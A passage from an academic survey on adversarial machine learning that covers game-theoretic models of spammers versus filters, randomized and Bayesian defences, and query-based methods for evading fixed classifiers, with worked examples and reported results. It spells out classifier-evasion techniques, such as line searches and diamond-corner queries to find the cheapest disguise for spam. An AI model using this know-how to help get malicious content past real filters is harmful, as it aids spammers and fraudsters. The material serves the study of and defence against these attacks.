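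"Equal odds" can mean that the learner picks the filter by tossing a coin and the spammer knows this, or that the spammer has no idea which filter is running. The calculation is the same, but in the second case the odds are only the spammer's guess and may be wrong. Suppose the filter is A, delivery is worth 3, and the spammer is 90% sure that the filter is B. The spammer expects to make 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 by adding "thesis" and "regards", so it adds them, but filter A blocks the message.

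Game theorists have modelled games in which the hidden information is the learner's move, the outcome of a random draw, the players' costs, or the trained model or its data. When one of these is hidden, the attacker usually still knows a good deal about the others.

### A hidden move and known costs

The Nash prediction game of Brückner and colleagues has the same kind of costs as the Stackelberg prediction game, with λ again setting the learner's penalty for large weights and ρ the attacker's penalty for changing messages. But the attacker now has to choose its altered messages without seeing the weights. Brückner and colleagues argue that playing a Nash equilibrium is rational only under four assumptions:

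1. Both players act at the same time.
2. Both know both cost functions and every move open to either player.
3. Both are rational, in the sense that each seeks the lowest cost for itself.
4. The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

The fourth assumption matters because the players can't coordinate. If there were two equilibria and each player followed a different one, both could end up with arbitrarily high costs.

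The learner's cost function is a sum over its training emails, so an attacker who knows this function, as the second assumption requires, also knows the training data, the features, the loss and the penalty on weights. In Biggio and Roli's notation, the attacker knows D, X and f. It isn't given the trained parameters w, but it can compute them because the game has only one equilibrium, which includes the learner's weights.

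An attacker in this game therefore can't see the filter but can deduce it. The main difference from the Stackelberg game is that the learner can no longer influence the attacker's response by publicly committing to a filter. This may partly explain why Nash logistic regression and the logistic Stackelberg method performed almost equally well in Brückner and Scheffer's tests.

In Nash logistic regression, the learner's loss on a message with score s and class y (1 for spam, −1 for legitimate) is log(1 + e^(−ys)). The attacker's loss is log(1 + e^s), whatever the class, so it always wants a lower score. Brückner and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium if

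λρ ≥ n Σ cᵢaᵢ

where n is the number of training messages, and cᵢ and aᵢ are the weights that the learner and the attacker give to message i. If all messages count equally, each weight is 1/n, and the condition becomes λρ ≥ 1. An attacker who can change messages cheaply has a small ρ, so the learner needs a large λ. With ρ = 1/4, for example, λ must be at least 4. The two penalties hold the players back, the learner near zero weights and the attacker near the original messages. If they are strong enough compared with the players' reactions to each other, the two best replies can meet at only one point.

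The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Brückner and colleagues ran their algorithms from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. The runs always reached the same equilibrium when the condition held, and still did when λρ fell short of the bound by a factor of up to 4. At a factor of 8 or 16, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

#### Estimating the attacker's costs

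To use the game, a learner needs a value for ρ, the attacker's parameter. Brückner and colleagues tested whether the learner could estimate one from recent mail, reasoning that spammers would already have begun to change their messages. They trained filters on samples from the oldest 2,000 emails in each collection, tuned ρ and the learner's own parameter, λ, on samples from the next 2,000, and tested on everything later. λ was fairly easy to tune this way, but ρ had almost no effect on performance on the recent mail, so there was hardly any basis for choosing it. The recent mail was also still too different from what came later. In the remaining experiments, they fixed ρ at 8 for Nash logistic regression.

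The second assumption is that both players know ρ exactly, but in the experiment the learner could barely estimate it from thousands of emails.

Brückner and colleagues also simulated the attack that their theory predicts. The simulated attacker knew less than the theory assumes, because it worked from its own sample of 400 emails rather than the learner's. It was a grey-box attacker with substitute data, in the terminology used earlier. The table gives the F-measure of ordinary logistic regression and of the Nash version, with and without this attack.

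| Email collection | Ordinary, no attack | Nash, no attack | Ordinary, attack | Nash, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter did better on all four collections under attack, but its loss without the attack could be larger than its gain with it. On the email provider's messages, it lost 0.033 without the attack and gained 0.013 with it. On the mailing lists, it lost 0.003 and gained 0.018.

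In tests on later, real emails, Nash logistic regression won 59 comparisons against ordinary logistic regression and lost 5. Against a worst-case method designed for a spammer who deletes the most damaging words, it won 57 and lost 5. Spam evidently changed in a way that fit the model's assumptions better than those of its rivals, but these results don't show whether spammers knew what the model assumes they know.

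### A hidden draw and known probabilities

An attacker who can compute the learner's move has the same advantage as one who sees it. The learner can prevent this by choosing its classifier at random. The attacker may then work out the probability of each choice, but not which classifier will receive its next input.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models a defender facing an agent who is an attacker with probability p and otherwise an ordinary user. An ordinary user's behaviour v follows a fixed distribution P(v). An attacker chooses v to maximise its reward R(v), minus a penalty d if the defender flags it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also loses f each time it flags an ordinary user. Both players know all of these quantities, including P(v).

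In most cases of interest, this game has no equilibrium in which the players act predictably. If the defender always used the same classifier, the attacker would choose a behaviour that it doesn't flag, and the defender would then want to switch classifiers. With N possible behaviours, there are up to 2^N possible classifiers. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender can do just as well by choosing at random among only the N + 1 threshold classifiers, which flag any behaviour whose reward to an attacker is high enough.

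The defender's flagging probabilities follow from the attacker's indifference. At equilibrium, every behaviour v that the attacker sometimes uses must give it the same expected payoff, or it would drop the worse ones. If π(v) is the probability that the defender flags v, then R(v) − d·π(v) must be the same for all these behaviours.

Suppose that an attacker loses 10 if detected and uses three behaviours with rewards of 2, 5 and 8, and that the defender never flags the first. The attacker's payoff is then 2 for each behaviour, so the defender must flag the second with probability 0.3 and the third with probability 0.6. It can do this with two thresholds, flagging both of the more rewarding behaviours with probability 0.3, only the most rewarding one with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4.

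The defender must be indifferent too. Let α(v) be the probability that an attacker chooses v. For any behaviour that the defender flags some of the time but not always, the benefit of catching attackers must equal the cost of false alarms:

p · d · α(v) = (1 − p) · f · P(v)

So α(v) is proportional to P(v), meaning the attacker imitates ordinary users, but only among the behaviours that reward it most. To compute this strategy, the attacker has to know how ordinary users behave, how common attackers are and how much false alarms hurt the defender, and it still knows all of this when the draw is kept secret.

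Dritsoula and colleagues point out that their model doesn't suit spam filters, because it lets the attacker keep its reward even when caught, whereas a blocked email earns nothing. They think it fits malicious phone apps better, since an app may have made money before the store removes it. They also assume that the penalty for being detected is the same for every attack, which would be wrong for tax fraud, where the fine depends on the amount.

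Their game has the same best replies as a zero-sum game, so the defender's equilibrium probabilities also protect it against an attacker who knows them, and the defender has to hide only which option it randomly draws. The same effect appeared in Fenaux and colleagues' image experiment, where knowing the probabilities gave the attacker no advantage.

#### Random weights

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) adds random choice to the game of Brückner and colleagues. The learner chooses the parameters of a probability distribution and draws its weights from it, and the attacker does the same for its altered data. Spammers and malware authors already do something similar when they pad messages with random dictionary words or code with random strings.

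The players move at the same time, and each knows the other's expected costs and available strategies. If the equilibrium is unique, the attacker can compute the distribution of the weights but never learns the weights themselves. Rota Bulò and colleagues explain that this uncertainty helps the defender because the attacker has to change its input more to keep the same chance of evasion. For example, a spammer might have to add four words instead of two.

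In tests on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files, classifiers based on the model achieved a better trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms than existing secure classifiers did. They did so even against attacks that differed from those in the model, which matters because a real attacker is unlikely to play the computed equilibrium.

Random choice is not always worthwhile. Dritsoula and colleagues describe work by Vorobeychik and Li that examines when a learner with two classifiers should always use one and when it should choose between them with equal probability. In the two-filter example, if filter B also blocked many more legitimate messages than filter A, tossing a coin would subject half the mail to B's higher error rate. When delivery is worth 5 to the spammer, it would do so without reducing spam. Random choice also protects the learner only while the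 attacker can't use test messages to find out which filter was chosen.

### Hidden costs and the beliefs that replace them

Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021) point out in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* that an internet security provider can hardly know its attackers' exact profits. Bayesian games allow for this uncertainty.

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, introduced such a game for regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a class. The attacker wants the prediction for input i to be close to a target tᵢ, while the learner wants it to be close to the true value yᵢ. In the version with squared losses, as Guo and colleagues restate it, an attacker with weights a = (a₁, …, aₙ) chooses the altered inputs z₁, …, zₙ to minimise

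Σ aᵢ (w·zᵢ − tᵢ)² + Σ ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The weights a measure how much the attacker cares about each prediction. Only the attacker knows them. The learner has a prior q, a probability distribution over a, and chooses w to minimise its average cost:

E[Σ cᵢ (w·zᵢ(a) − yᵢ)²] + ‖w‖², with a drawn from q

Here zᵢ(a) is the altered input that an attacker with weights a would choose. At a Bayesian equilibrium, the learner's w is the best reply to the distribution q over possible attackers, and each possible attacker's inputs are the best reply to w. If q puts all its probability on one value of a, the learner is certain of the attacker's weights and the game becomes an ordinary Nash game.

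A learner can't simply replace the prior with its average. If the input is x = 1, the weight is w = 1 and the attacker wants the prediction to be 0, the attacker's best choice is z = 1/(1 + a). A learner that thinks a is equally likely to be 0 or 4 should expect the input to stay at 1 or fall to 0.2, which averages 0.6. The average value of a is 2, which the learner knows is not the true value, and an attacker with a = 2 would lower the input to 0.33. A learner that planned for this attacker would expect the input to change by 0.67, but the average change is 0.4.

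Großhans and colleagues give conditions for a unique equilibrium. Guo and colleagues note that these conditions cover only squared losses. They extend the result to a wider class of smooth, convex costs, including the logistic losses common in spam filtering, and provide algorithms that they prove converge.

Hiding the attacker's costs from the learner adds to what the attacker is assumed to know. The attacker moves without seeing w, so it has to predict w. The learner's choice of w depends on q, so the attacker also needs to know what the learner believes about it. According to Guo and colleagues, Harsanyi's original result on the existence of an equilibrium in Bayesian games explicitly assumed that the players share a common prior and that this prior is common knowledge.

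#### Several types of fraudster

Roussillon and Loiseau's *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* extends the model of Dritsoula and colleagues to a defender who doesn't know which type of attacker it faces. An attacker of type i gains Uᵢ(v) from an undetected attack v and loses Lᵢ(v) from a detected one, and the defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's. The defender has a prior over the types, and both players know everything else, including the distribution of legitimate data.

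The defender's best strategy takes a simple form. It chooses a cap Gᵢ on what each type can expect to gain, then flags each input just often enough to enforce the caps. If the defender flags v with probability π(v), the expected gain of type i is Uᵢ(v) − π(v)(Uᵢ(v) + Lᵢ(v)). Setting this to be at most Gᵢ gives

π(v) = max{0, maxᵢ (Uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ) / (Uᵢ(v) + Lᵢ(v))}

The defender therefore has to find only one number per type, however many inputs are possible. Lower caps reduce the damage from attacks but cause more false alarms.

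Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate this with 284,807 credit card transactions from September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They assume that a fraudster gains the amount A of an undetected payment and loses nothing if caught. The probability of flagging a payment above the cap G then becomes π = 1 − G/A. With a cap of €70, the bank never flags a €60 payment, flags a €100 payment with probability 0.3, and flags a €700 payment with probability 0.9. A fraudster expects to gain €70 from any payment above the cap, and so has no reason to prefer one of these amounts to another.

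The cost of a false alarm determines where the cap should be. Suppose that blocking an honest payment costs the bank a fraction ℓ of its amount. Raising the cap by €1 costs the bank €1 for each fraudster, and saves it ℓ euros for each honest payment above the cap. With a share p of attacks, the two balance when

share of honest payments above the cap = p / ((1 − p) ℓ)

About 29% of honest payments should exceed the cap when ℓ = 0.006, and only about 2% when ℓ = 0.074. This agrees with Roussillon and Loiseau's results, in which the bank flags a €700 payment with a probability of about 0.9 when ℓ = 0.006 and 0.1 when ℓ = 0.074.

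The example uses real data, but Roussillon and Loiseau replaced the recorded frauds with their model's ideal fraudster. They included only one type of attacker, so the example doesn't test how well the defender copes with uncertainty about types.

They do relax some of the assumptions about the defender, which can learn nearly optimal caps from a labelled sample without knowing the distribution of legitimate data, the share of attacks or the probability of each type. The defender still needs to know what each type would gain or lose from each input in the sample, the kind of information that Brückner and colleagues could hardly estimate.

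The assumptions about the attacker matter less here, because the game is essentially zero-sum: the attacker can't affect the cost of false alarms. The caps hold whatever the attacker knows about π, provided that the defender has the attacker's payoffs right. Roussillon and Loiseau therefore note that a defender who moves first in a Stackelberg game would choose a strategy with the same property.

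#### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption of common knowledge entirely. It supports one player's decisions, here the learner's, by forecasting the attacker's behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* (2020) applies it to a grey-box attacker who has the training data but no access to the algorithm. Standard game theory would treat this as a signalling game, in which the learner has private information and the attacker draws conclusions from what it sees.

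The learner instead models the attacker's decision problem. For this it needs the attacker's beliefs about the hidden information and about what each attack would achieve, and the attacker's utility for each result. The learner doesn't know any of these, so it puts a probability distribution over them. It can then repeatedly draw a possible attacker at random and work out what that attacker would do. From the frequencies, it forecasts the attack for each defence it might choose, and it picks the defence with the best expected result.

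As a small example with the two filters, suppose the learner thinks that delivery is worth either 3 or 5 to the spammer, and that the spammer either considers the filters equally likely or assigns 90% probability to filter B. The learner considers all four combinations equally likely.

| Spammer's belief | Delivery worth 3 | Delivery worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | Gives up | Adds all four words |
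| 90% sure of filter B | Adds "thesis" and "regards" | Adds "thesis" and "regards" |

Filter A would let the spam through in one case out of four, and filter B in three out of four. If the filters are otherwise equally good, the learner should use A.

This method doesn't require the spammer to know the learner's costs or beliefs. But the learner must now forecast the attack itself instead of deriving it from an equilibrium. The forecast assumes that the attacker maximises expected utility, and it depends on a prior over what the attacker believes about the learner. In the example, the learner favours filter A because it believes many spammers expect filter B. A spammer who guessed this reasoning would expect filter A. The learner can account for such spammers, and for those who reason a step further, only by including them in its prior.

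A learner has no obvious source of reliable information of this kind. Brückner and colleagues had trouble with a single number describing the spammers' costs, and beliefs are even harder to infer from data. The advantage of adversarial risk analysis is that it makes these assumptions explicit, so a security expert can dispute them.

### Hidden data and hidden models

An attacker may know the learner's method and costs but lack the data the learner trained on. Hypothesis-testing games isolate the effect of lacking that data. The defender sees a sequence of observations and must decide whether it came from a legitimate source. In *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019), for example, the sequence comes from an attacker with a given probability. The attacker chooses the distribution of its observations from a permitted set and tries to pass as a normal user, while the defender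 tries to minimise classification errors.

In *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game With Training Data* (2014), Barni and Tondi study zero-sum games in which the defender doesn't know the legitimate distribution and has to rely on a training sequence from the source. They compare a version in which the attacker has the same training sequence with one in which it has an independent sequence from the same source. The attacker knows the source equally well in both versions, but it knows what the defender saw only in the first.

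Suppose that a legitimate source produces ones and zeros with equal probability. The defender's training sequence happens to contain 48% ones, and the defender accepts any sequence within 5 percentage points of this, so the upper limit is 53%. The attacker has a sequence with 60% ones and wants to get it accepted with as few changes as possible. If the attacker knows the 5-point rule and has the defender's training sequence, it can reduce the ones to exactly 53%. If it knows the rule but has to rely on a different training sequence from the same source, with 51% ones, it estimates the limit at 56% and gets caught. It could leave a margin for error, but this would take more changes. As the training sequences get longer, both percentages approach 50%, so in this example keeping the training data secret protects a learner with little data more than one with a lot.

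*Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) instead hides the trained model from the attacker, who can neither see nor query it but knows the class of models it belongs to, such as networks with a certain architecture. A generator that alters inputs plays a zero-sum game against a classifier from this class, which tries to label the altered inputs correctly. The paper proves that the game has an equilibrium and that the best generator can attack any classifier in the class. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images, the resulting attacks transferred to unseen models better than those from earlier methods.

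The spammer who adds all four words does the same thing on a small scale. They know the filter is A or B but not which one, so they prepare a message that defeats both. If there were fifty possible filters with different weak points, they would need a hundred words and would probably give up. The protection a secret model offers therefore depends on how many different models the attacker has to consider and whether one change to the input can defeat them all. Transfer attacks on image classifiers work because a change that fools one network often fools others.

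### When secrecy hurts the learner

Secrecy can't hurt the learner in a zero-sum game, but it can when the players' interests partly overlap. In the following game, each cell lists the learner's payoff first and the attacker's second.

| | Attacker plays left | Attacker plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Learner plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the players move at the same time, the learner plays top, because top gives it 1 more than bottom whatever the attacker does. The attacker can work this out and plays left, so the learner gets 2. If the learner instead commits to bottom and the attacker can see this, the attacker's best reply is right, and the learner gets 3.

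The attacker must see the learner's choice, and the learner must be unable to change it. Once the attacker has chosen right, the learner would do better to switch to top and get 4. An attacker who expected the switch would play left instead. A learner that can secretly replace its classifier therefore loses the benefit of announcing it.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study the same problem for applicants who adapt to a classifier. Banks, for instance, often keep their credit-scoring rules secret, so applicants try to infer the rule and adapt to their guess. Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the learner's error when applicants have to guess the rule, minus its error when they can see it. They give a condition under which this price is positive, so that the learner would do better to publish the rule.

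In the example of the school that counts books, keeping the threshold secret can cause many wrong rejections. With a public threshold of 299 and families willing to buy up to 99 books, the school admitted exactly those who started with at least 200. Suppose it keeps the threshold secret and families, judging by which of their neighbours got in, estimate it at 290. Families with 200 to 289 books buy just enough to reach 290, and those with 290 or more buy none. Because the guess is nine books too low, the school rejects every family that started with 200 to 298, all of which it meant to accept. If the families had guessed 310 instead, those with 211 or more would have bought enough to get in, and the school would have wrongly rejected only those with 200 to 210.

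## Querying a fixed classifier

A spammer who can't inspect a filter can still open an account behind it, send test messages and check which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek (2005) built a theory of such attacks in *Adversarial Learning*. They argued that real attackers rarely have perfect knowledge of a classifier and must combine what they already know with observation and experiment.

They called the attacker's task adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). The attacker has an ideal input x, such as the message with the best sales pitch, and pays for every departure from it. An altered version z costs

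cost(z) = Σ aᵢ |zᵢ − xᵢ|

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name from an advertisement, for example, costs more than removing most other words. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it accepts, and it can submit any other input to see the classifier's decision. It succeeds if it finds an accepted input that costs at most k times the lowest possible cost, where k is a fixed factor such as 2.

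The number of queries must be polynomial, which roughly means it can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of features. With 20 yes-or-no features, a limit of the number of features squared would allow 400 queries, while trying every combination would take 2²⁰, or about a million.

### Why evasion can be easier than copying

The attacker needs only one good input. A spammer who has found two words that get a message past the filter, and knows that no single word would, doesn't need to learn anything else about the filter.

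*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) formalizes the difference between copying a classifier and evading it. After any series of queries, many classifiers are still consistent with the answers. An attacker who wants to copy the classifier has to narrow these down until those that remain agree on almost every input. Evasion only requires finding one input that gets past all the remaining classifiers and, for each of them, is close to the smallest change from the attacker's preferred input that would work. The classifiers can still disagree about other inputs.

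Evasion isn't always easy. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that accepts only two inputs. If the attacker starts with the one it likes less, every other input it tries is blocked until it happens to try the one it prefers. A guarantee of easy evasion therefore has to be limited to particular kinds of classifier.

### Searching along a line

Lowd and Meek's main results are for linear classifiers, which block an input when the weighted sum of its features is above a threshold. If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker can estimate the weights as follows:

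1. Start from the blocked example and change its features one by one to match the accepted example. When the decision flips, the last feature to change must have a weight other than zero.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the input is only just accepted.
3. Move the feature one unit further into the accepted region. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the attacker can set this feature's weight to 1, which puts the input 1 below the threshold.
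4. For each other feature, find how far it must move to bring the input back to the threshold. If it takes half a unit, the weight is 2, and if it takes four units, the weight is 1/4.

The lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost per unit. Suppose the score must fall by 3, and one feature has a weight of 2 and costs 1 per unit, while another has a weight of 3 and costs 2 per unit. The attacker can change the first by 1.5 units at a cost of 1.5, or the second by 1 unit at a cost of 2. Any mixture of the two costs an amount in between. With polynomially many queries, the attacker can get arbitrarily close to the lowest cost.

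This method fails for yes-or-no features such as words. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the decision is NP-hard. Suppose three words have weights of 3, 5 and 8, a fourth has a weight of 0.5, and the filter blocks scores above 11. The fourth word matters because a message with the words weighted 3 and 8 scores exactly 11, and adding the fourth word gets it blocked. If the threshold were 10, the fourth word would never matter, because no combination of the other three adds up to 10. With thousands of words, checking for such a combination can be infeasible even for someone who knows all the weights.

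An attacker can still find a disguise that needs fairly few changes if every added or removed word counts equally. The attacker starts with the accepted example and treats it as a list of changes to the ideal message. It then undoes any single change, or replaces any two with one new change, whenever the filter still accepts the result. It stops when neither step works.

Suppose filter A from the earlier example also gives a weight of −0.5 to each of six other words. The spam scores 3, and adding all six words lowers the score to 0, so the message gets through. The spammer can replace two of them with "meeting", which lowers the score to −1, and then drop two more, which raises it back to 0. Finally, the spammer can replace the last two of the original six with "agenda", which leaves two added words, the minimum needed.

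Lowd and Meek prove that the attacker's final disguise never uses more than twice the minimum number of changes. If it did, the most useful change in the disguise with the fewest changes would achieve more than the two least useful changes in the attacker's disguise combined, and the attacker would already have replaced those two with that one.

### The Hotmail study

Lowd and Meek tested this method on two linear spam filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy. Both were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The filters used almost 290,000 features, and each blocked 10% of legitimate test mail.

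The simulated spammer didn't know all these features. It chose words from one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words. For each combination of filter and list, Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times, each starting from one spam message and one legitimate message. The table gives medians for the runs that got past the first step. The cost ratio is the cost of the disguise divided by the lowest possible cost.

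| Word list | Filter | Words changed | Cost ratio | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| Common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| Common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
| Random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
| Random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

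No disguise cost more than 1.5 times the minimum, well below the guaranteed limit of twice the minimum. The number of queries varied much more. At one test message per second, 9,000 queries would take two and a half hours and 261,000 would take three days. The slowest run needed almost 6.5 million, or about 75 days. Lowd and Meek designed their algorithm to be easy to analyse, and say that a spammer who knew more about the domain could use far fewer queries.

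The spammer had some inside information, since every word on its lists was a feature of the filter and the list of common words came from the filter's training mail. Random words worked about as well as common ones, so knowing which words were common made little difference.

The attack failed at the first step in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs. The spammer could change only the body of the message, and features outside the body sometimes determined the decision. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could also change the subject line or start from a different pair of messages. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

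### What the attacker still gets for free

In Biggio and Roli's notation, Lowd and Meek's attacker starts with the features X and the general form of the algorithm f, but without the training data D or the weights w. The theory also makes several assumptions in the attacker's favour:

- **The attacker knows the features.** The Hotmail study relaxes this assumption, but the proofs depend on it.
- **It can construct any input.** A query is a list of feature values, and the attacker must turn it into a real email or program. Nelson and colleagues call this "a generally difficult task". The result may also be useless. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) recounts a 1992 study in which a learning program composed its own queries about handwritten characters, and people often found them meaningless.
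- **It has one blocked and one accepted example.** This is easy to arrange for email, and Lowd and Meek say the same of most domains.
- **Queries are free.** The attacker tries to use few of them, but they don't reduce its payoff and nobody reacts to them. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) assumes instead that security systems log queries and can slow or cut off a user's access.
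- **The classifier never changes**, and it always gives the same answer to the same input.

Lowd and Meek acknowledge most of these limits. They ask what an attacker could learn from observation alone, how it could handle noisy answers, and how long knowledge that defeats a filter would remain useful.

### From straight boundaries to curved ones

Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to "convex-inducing" classifiers, for which either the blocked or the accepted inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. They include all linear classifiers, as well as anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere around normal behaviour. The attacker knows that the classifier is convex-inducing but not which one it is.

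If the blocked set is convex, the attacker can test whether any evasion costs C or less by querying a small part of the input space. When costs add up across features, as in Lowd and Meek's model, the inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around the ideal input. With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, each of which differs from the ideal input in only one feature. The attacker queries these corners. If the classifier blocks all of them, convexity means it blocks the whole diamond, so any evasion costs more than C. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has found an evasion that costs C.

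The attacker then repeats this with other values of C. Suppose there are two features, and the attacker knows that the lowest cost is between 1 and 16. It first tries C = 4, which takes at most four queries. If the classifier blocks all four corners, the lowest cost is between 4 and 16, so the attacker tries C = 8 next. After two rounds, it knows the lowest cost to within a factor of 2. With 1,000 features and the same starting range, getting within 10% takes five rounds and at most 10,000 queries.

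The attacker learns very little else about the boundary. Copying an arbitrary convex set can take exponentially many queries in the number of features, so evasion is much easier than copying here. A refined version of the search even needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's line searches on linear classifiers. Nelson and colleagues prove that the attacker needs at least as many queries as there are features in the worst case, so no method can do much better. With fewer queries, two classifiers could give the same answers even though no single input is close to the cheapest for both.

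If the accepted set is convex instead, an edge of the diamond can touch it even when the classifier rejects every corner. Nelson and colleagues therefore use a random walk through the accepted region, and after each round they discard the part farther from the diamond's center. The number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, where D is the number of features. The theory counts this as efficient because it is polynomial, but for 100 features D⁵ is 10 billion, which may be impractical.

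The way the attacker measures costs also matters. If the blocked set is convex and the cost is the straight-line distance from the ideal input, the attacker needs at least

α^((D−2)/2) queries, with α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)

in the worst case to get within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost. With 100 features, getting within 10% takes more than 10³⁷ queries, but getting within a factor of 2 could take as few as about 1.3 million. The reason is geometric: the attacker has to show that a whole ball of inputs is blocked, and it takes a huge number of points to enclose a ball closely in many dimensions. This bound is for the hardest classifiers of this type, and many others, including linear ones, are much easier to evade.

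### How many queries the attacker can't do without

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) treats black-box and white-box attacks as two ends of a scale measured by the number of queries the attacker can make. Queries add to what the attacker knew at the start, and unlimited queries let it learn the classifier's output for every input. The paper defines query complexity as the fewest queries an attacker needs to cause at least half the errors that a fully informed attacker could, for at least 99% of the training sets the learner might have drawn.

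This attacker can make only a limited number of queries, but it has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the learning algorithm. It doesn't know the training set or any random choices made in training. If it knew both, it could compute the classifier itself and would need no queries.

The lower bound comes from counting. With q yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^q possible patterns of answers, so the attacker can choose between at most 2^q plans. Suppose that no single plan works against more than a share s of the possible classifiers. If the attacker may fail with probability κ, it needs

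q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / s)

For filters A and B, a plan to add two words works against one of them, so s is 1/2 and the spammer needs one query to be certain of success. A plan to add all four words works against both, so s is 1 and the spammer needs no queries.

A classifier is therefore hard to attack when its boundary could take many different forms that each require a different attack. Głuch and Urbanke prove this for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. In their artificial task, the two classes lie on two parallel lines, and the number of queries the attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. The boundary at any point depends only on nearby examples, so a query in one place reveals nothing about distant places. If the boundary is straight, however, the attacker can find two points on it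 by repeated halving and draw the line through them, however much data the learner used.

They also show that, for a broad class of learning algorithms, the bound rises as the classifier becomes more accurate, because an accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes for the attacker to find, but it rises slowly. Even under favourable assumptions, if the classifier errs on one in a million ordinary inputs and a fully informed attacker could raise that error rate to one in two, the bound rules out only attacks with fewer than 18 queries. Głuch and Urbanke (2021) later concede in *Adversarial Robustness* that results like these show security only for some artificial data distributions.

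Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, find that easy attacks can benefit the learner. If an attacker can always find adversarial inputs with polynomially many queries, this can imply that a learner can train a robust classifier from a reasonable amount of data.

### Answers that reveal less

The counting argument assumes yes-or-no answers. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), which studies attacks on language models, gives a more general version. In this version, the minimum number of queries is inversely proportional to the information in each answer, so the learner can double that minimum by halving the information.

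A confidence score reveals more than a label. *SoK* (2024) proves that an attacker can always work out the label from the scores but can't reconstruct the scores from labels alone. With filter A, for example, adding "meeting" alone lowers the spam's score from 3 to 1. A spammer who sees the score learns which filter is running, but one who sees only the decision learns nothing, because the message is blocked either way. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that an attacker who sees only labels has to search at the decision boundary, because labels change only there.

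The learner can also add noise to its answers, but researchers disagree about how much this helps. *Stochastic-HMDs* (2021) studies malware detectors that make random errors because their hardware runs at a reduced voltage, and uses learning theory to argue that these detectors are harder to copy than ordinary ones. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts a label-only attack to noisy answers and reports that the adapted attack works as well against randomised defences as the original does against undefended models. Both findings can hold, because an attacker may be able to evade a classifier that is hard to copy.

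An attacker can often remove noise by repeating its queries. If each answer is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right 94% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the noise is fixed for each input, because asking again produces the same error. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) considers a model with this kind of noise. Repeating queries also doesn't let the attacker predict a fresh random choice, such as a coin toss between filters A and B for every message.

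### What a probe is worth

If the learner uses the same filter throughout, the spammer in the earlier example, who thinks that filters A and B are equally likely, can find out which one is in use. The spammer sends a copy of its spam with "meeting" and "agenda" added to its own test account. If the message arrives, the filter is A, and if not, it is B. The spammer has to add two words and gains nothing from the test message itself, but it learns which two words to add from then on.

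In a campaign of n messages, with each delivery worth 3, the spammer then earns 3 − 2 = 1 per message, for a total payoff of n − 2. Without the probe, the spammer would give up and earn 0, so the probe is worthwhile only if the campaign has more than two messages. If each delivery is worth 5, the spammer earns 1 per message without the probe, by adding all four words, and 3 per message with it.

| Messages in campaign | Delivery worth 3, no probe | Delivery worth 3, probe | Delivery worth 5, no probe | Delivery worth 5, probe |
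|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 28 |

If the filter revealed its score, the spammer could probe with "meeting" alone, which would cut the probe's cost from 2 to 1. At a delivery value of 3, the spammer would recover that cost from the second message on.

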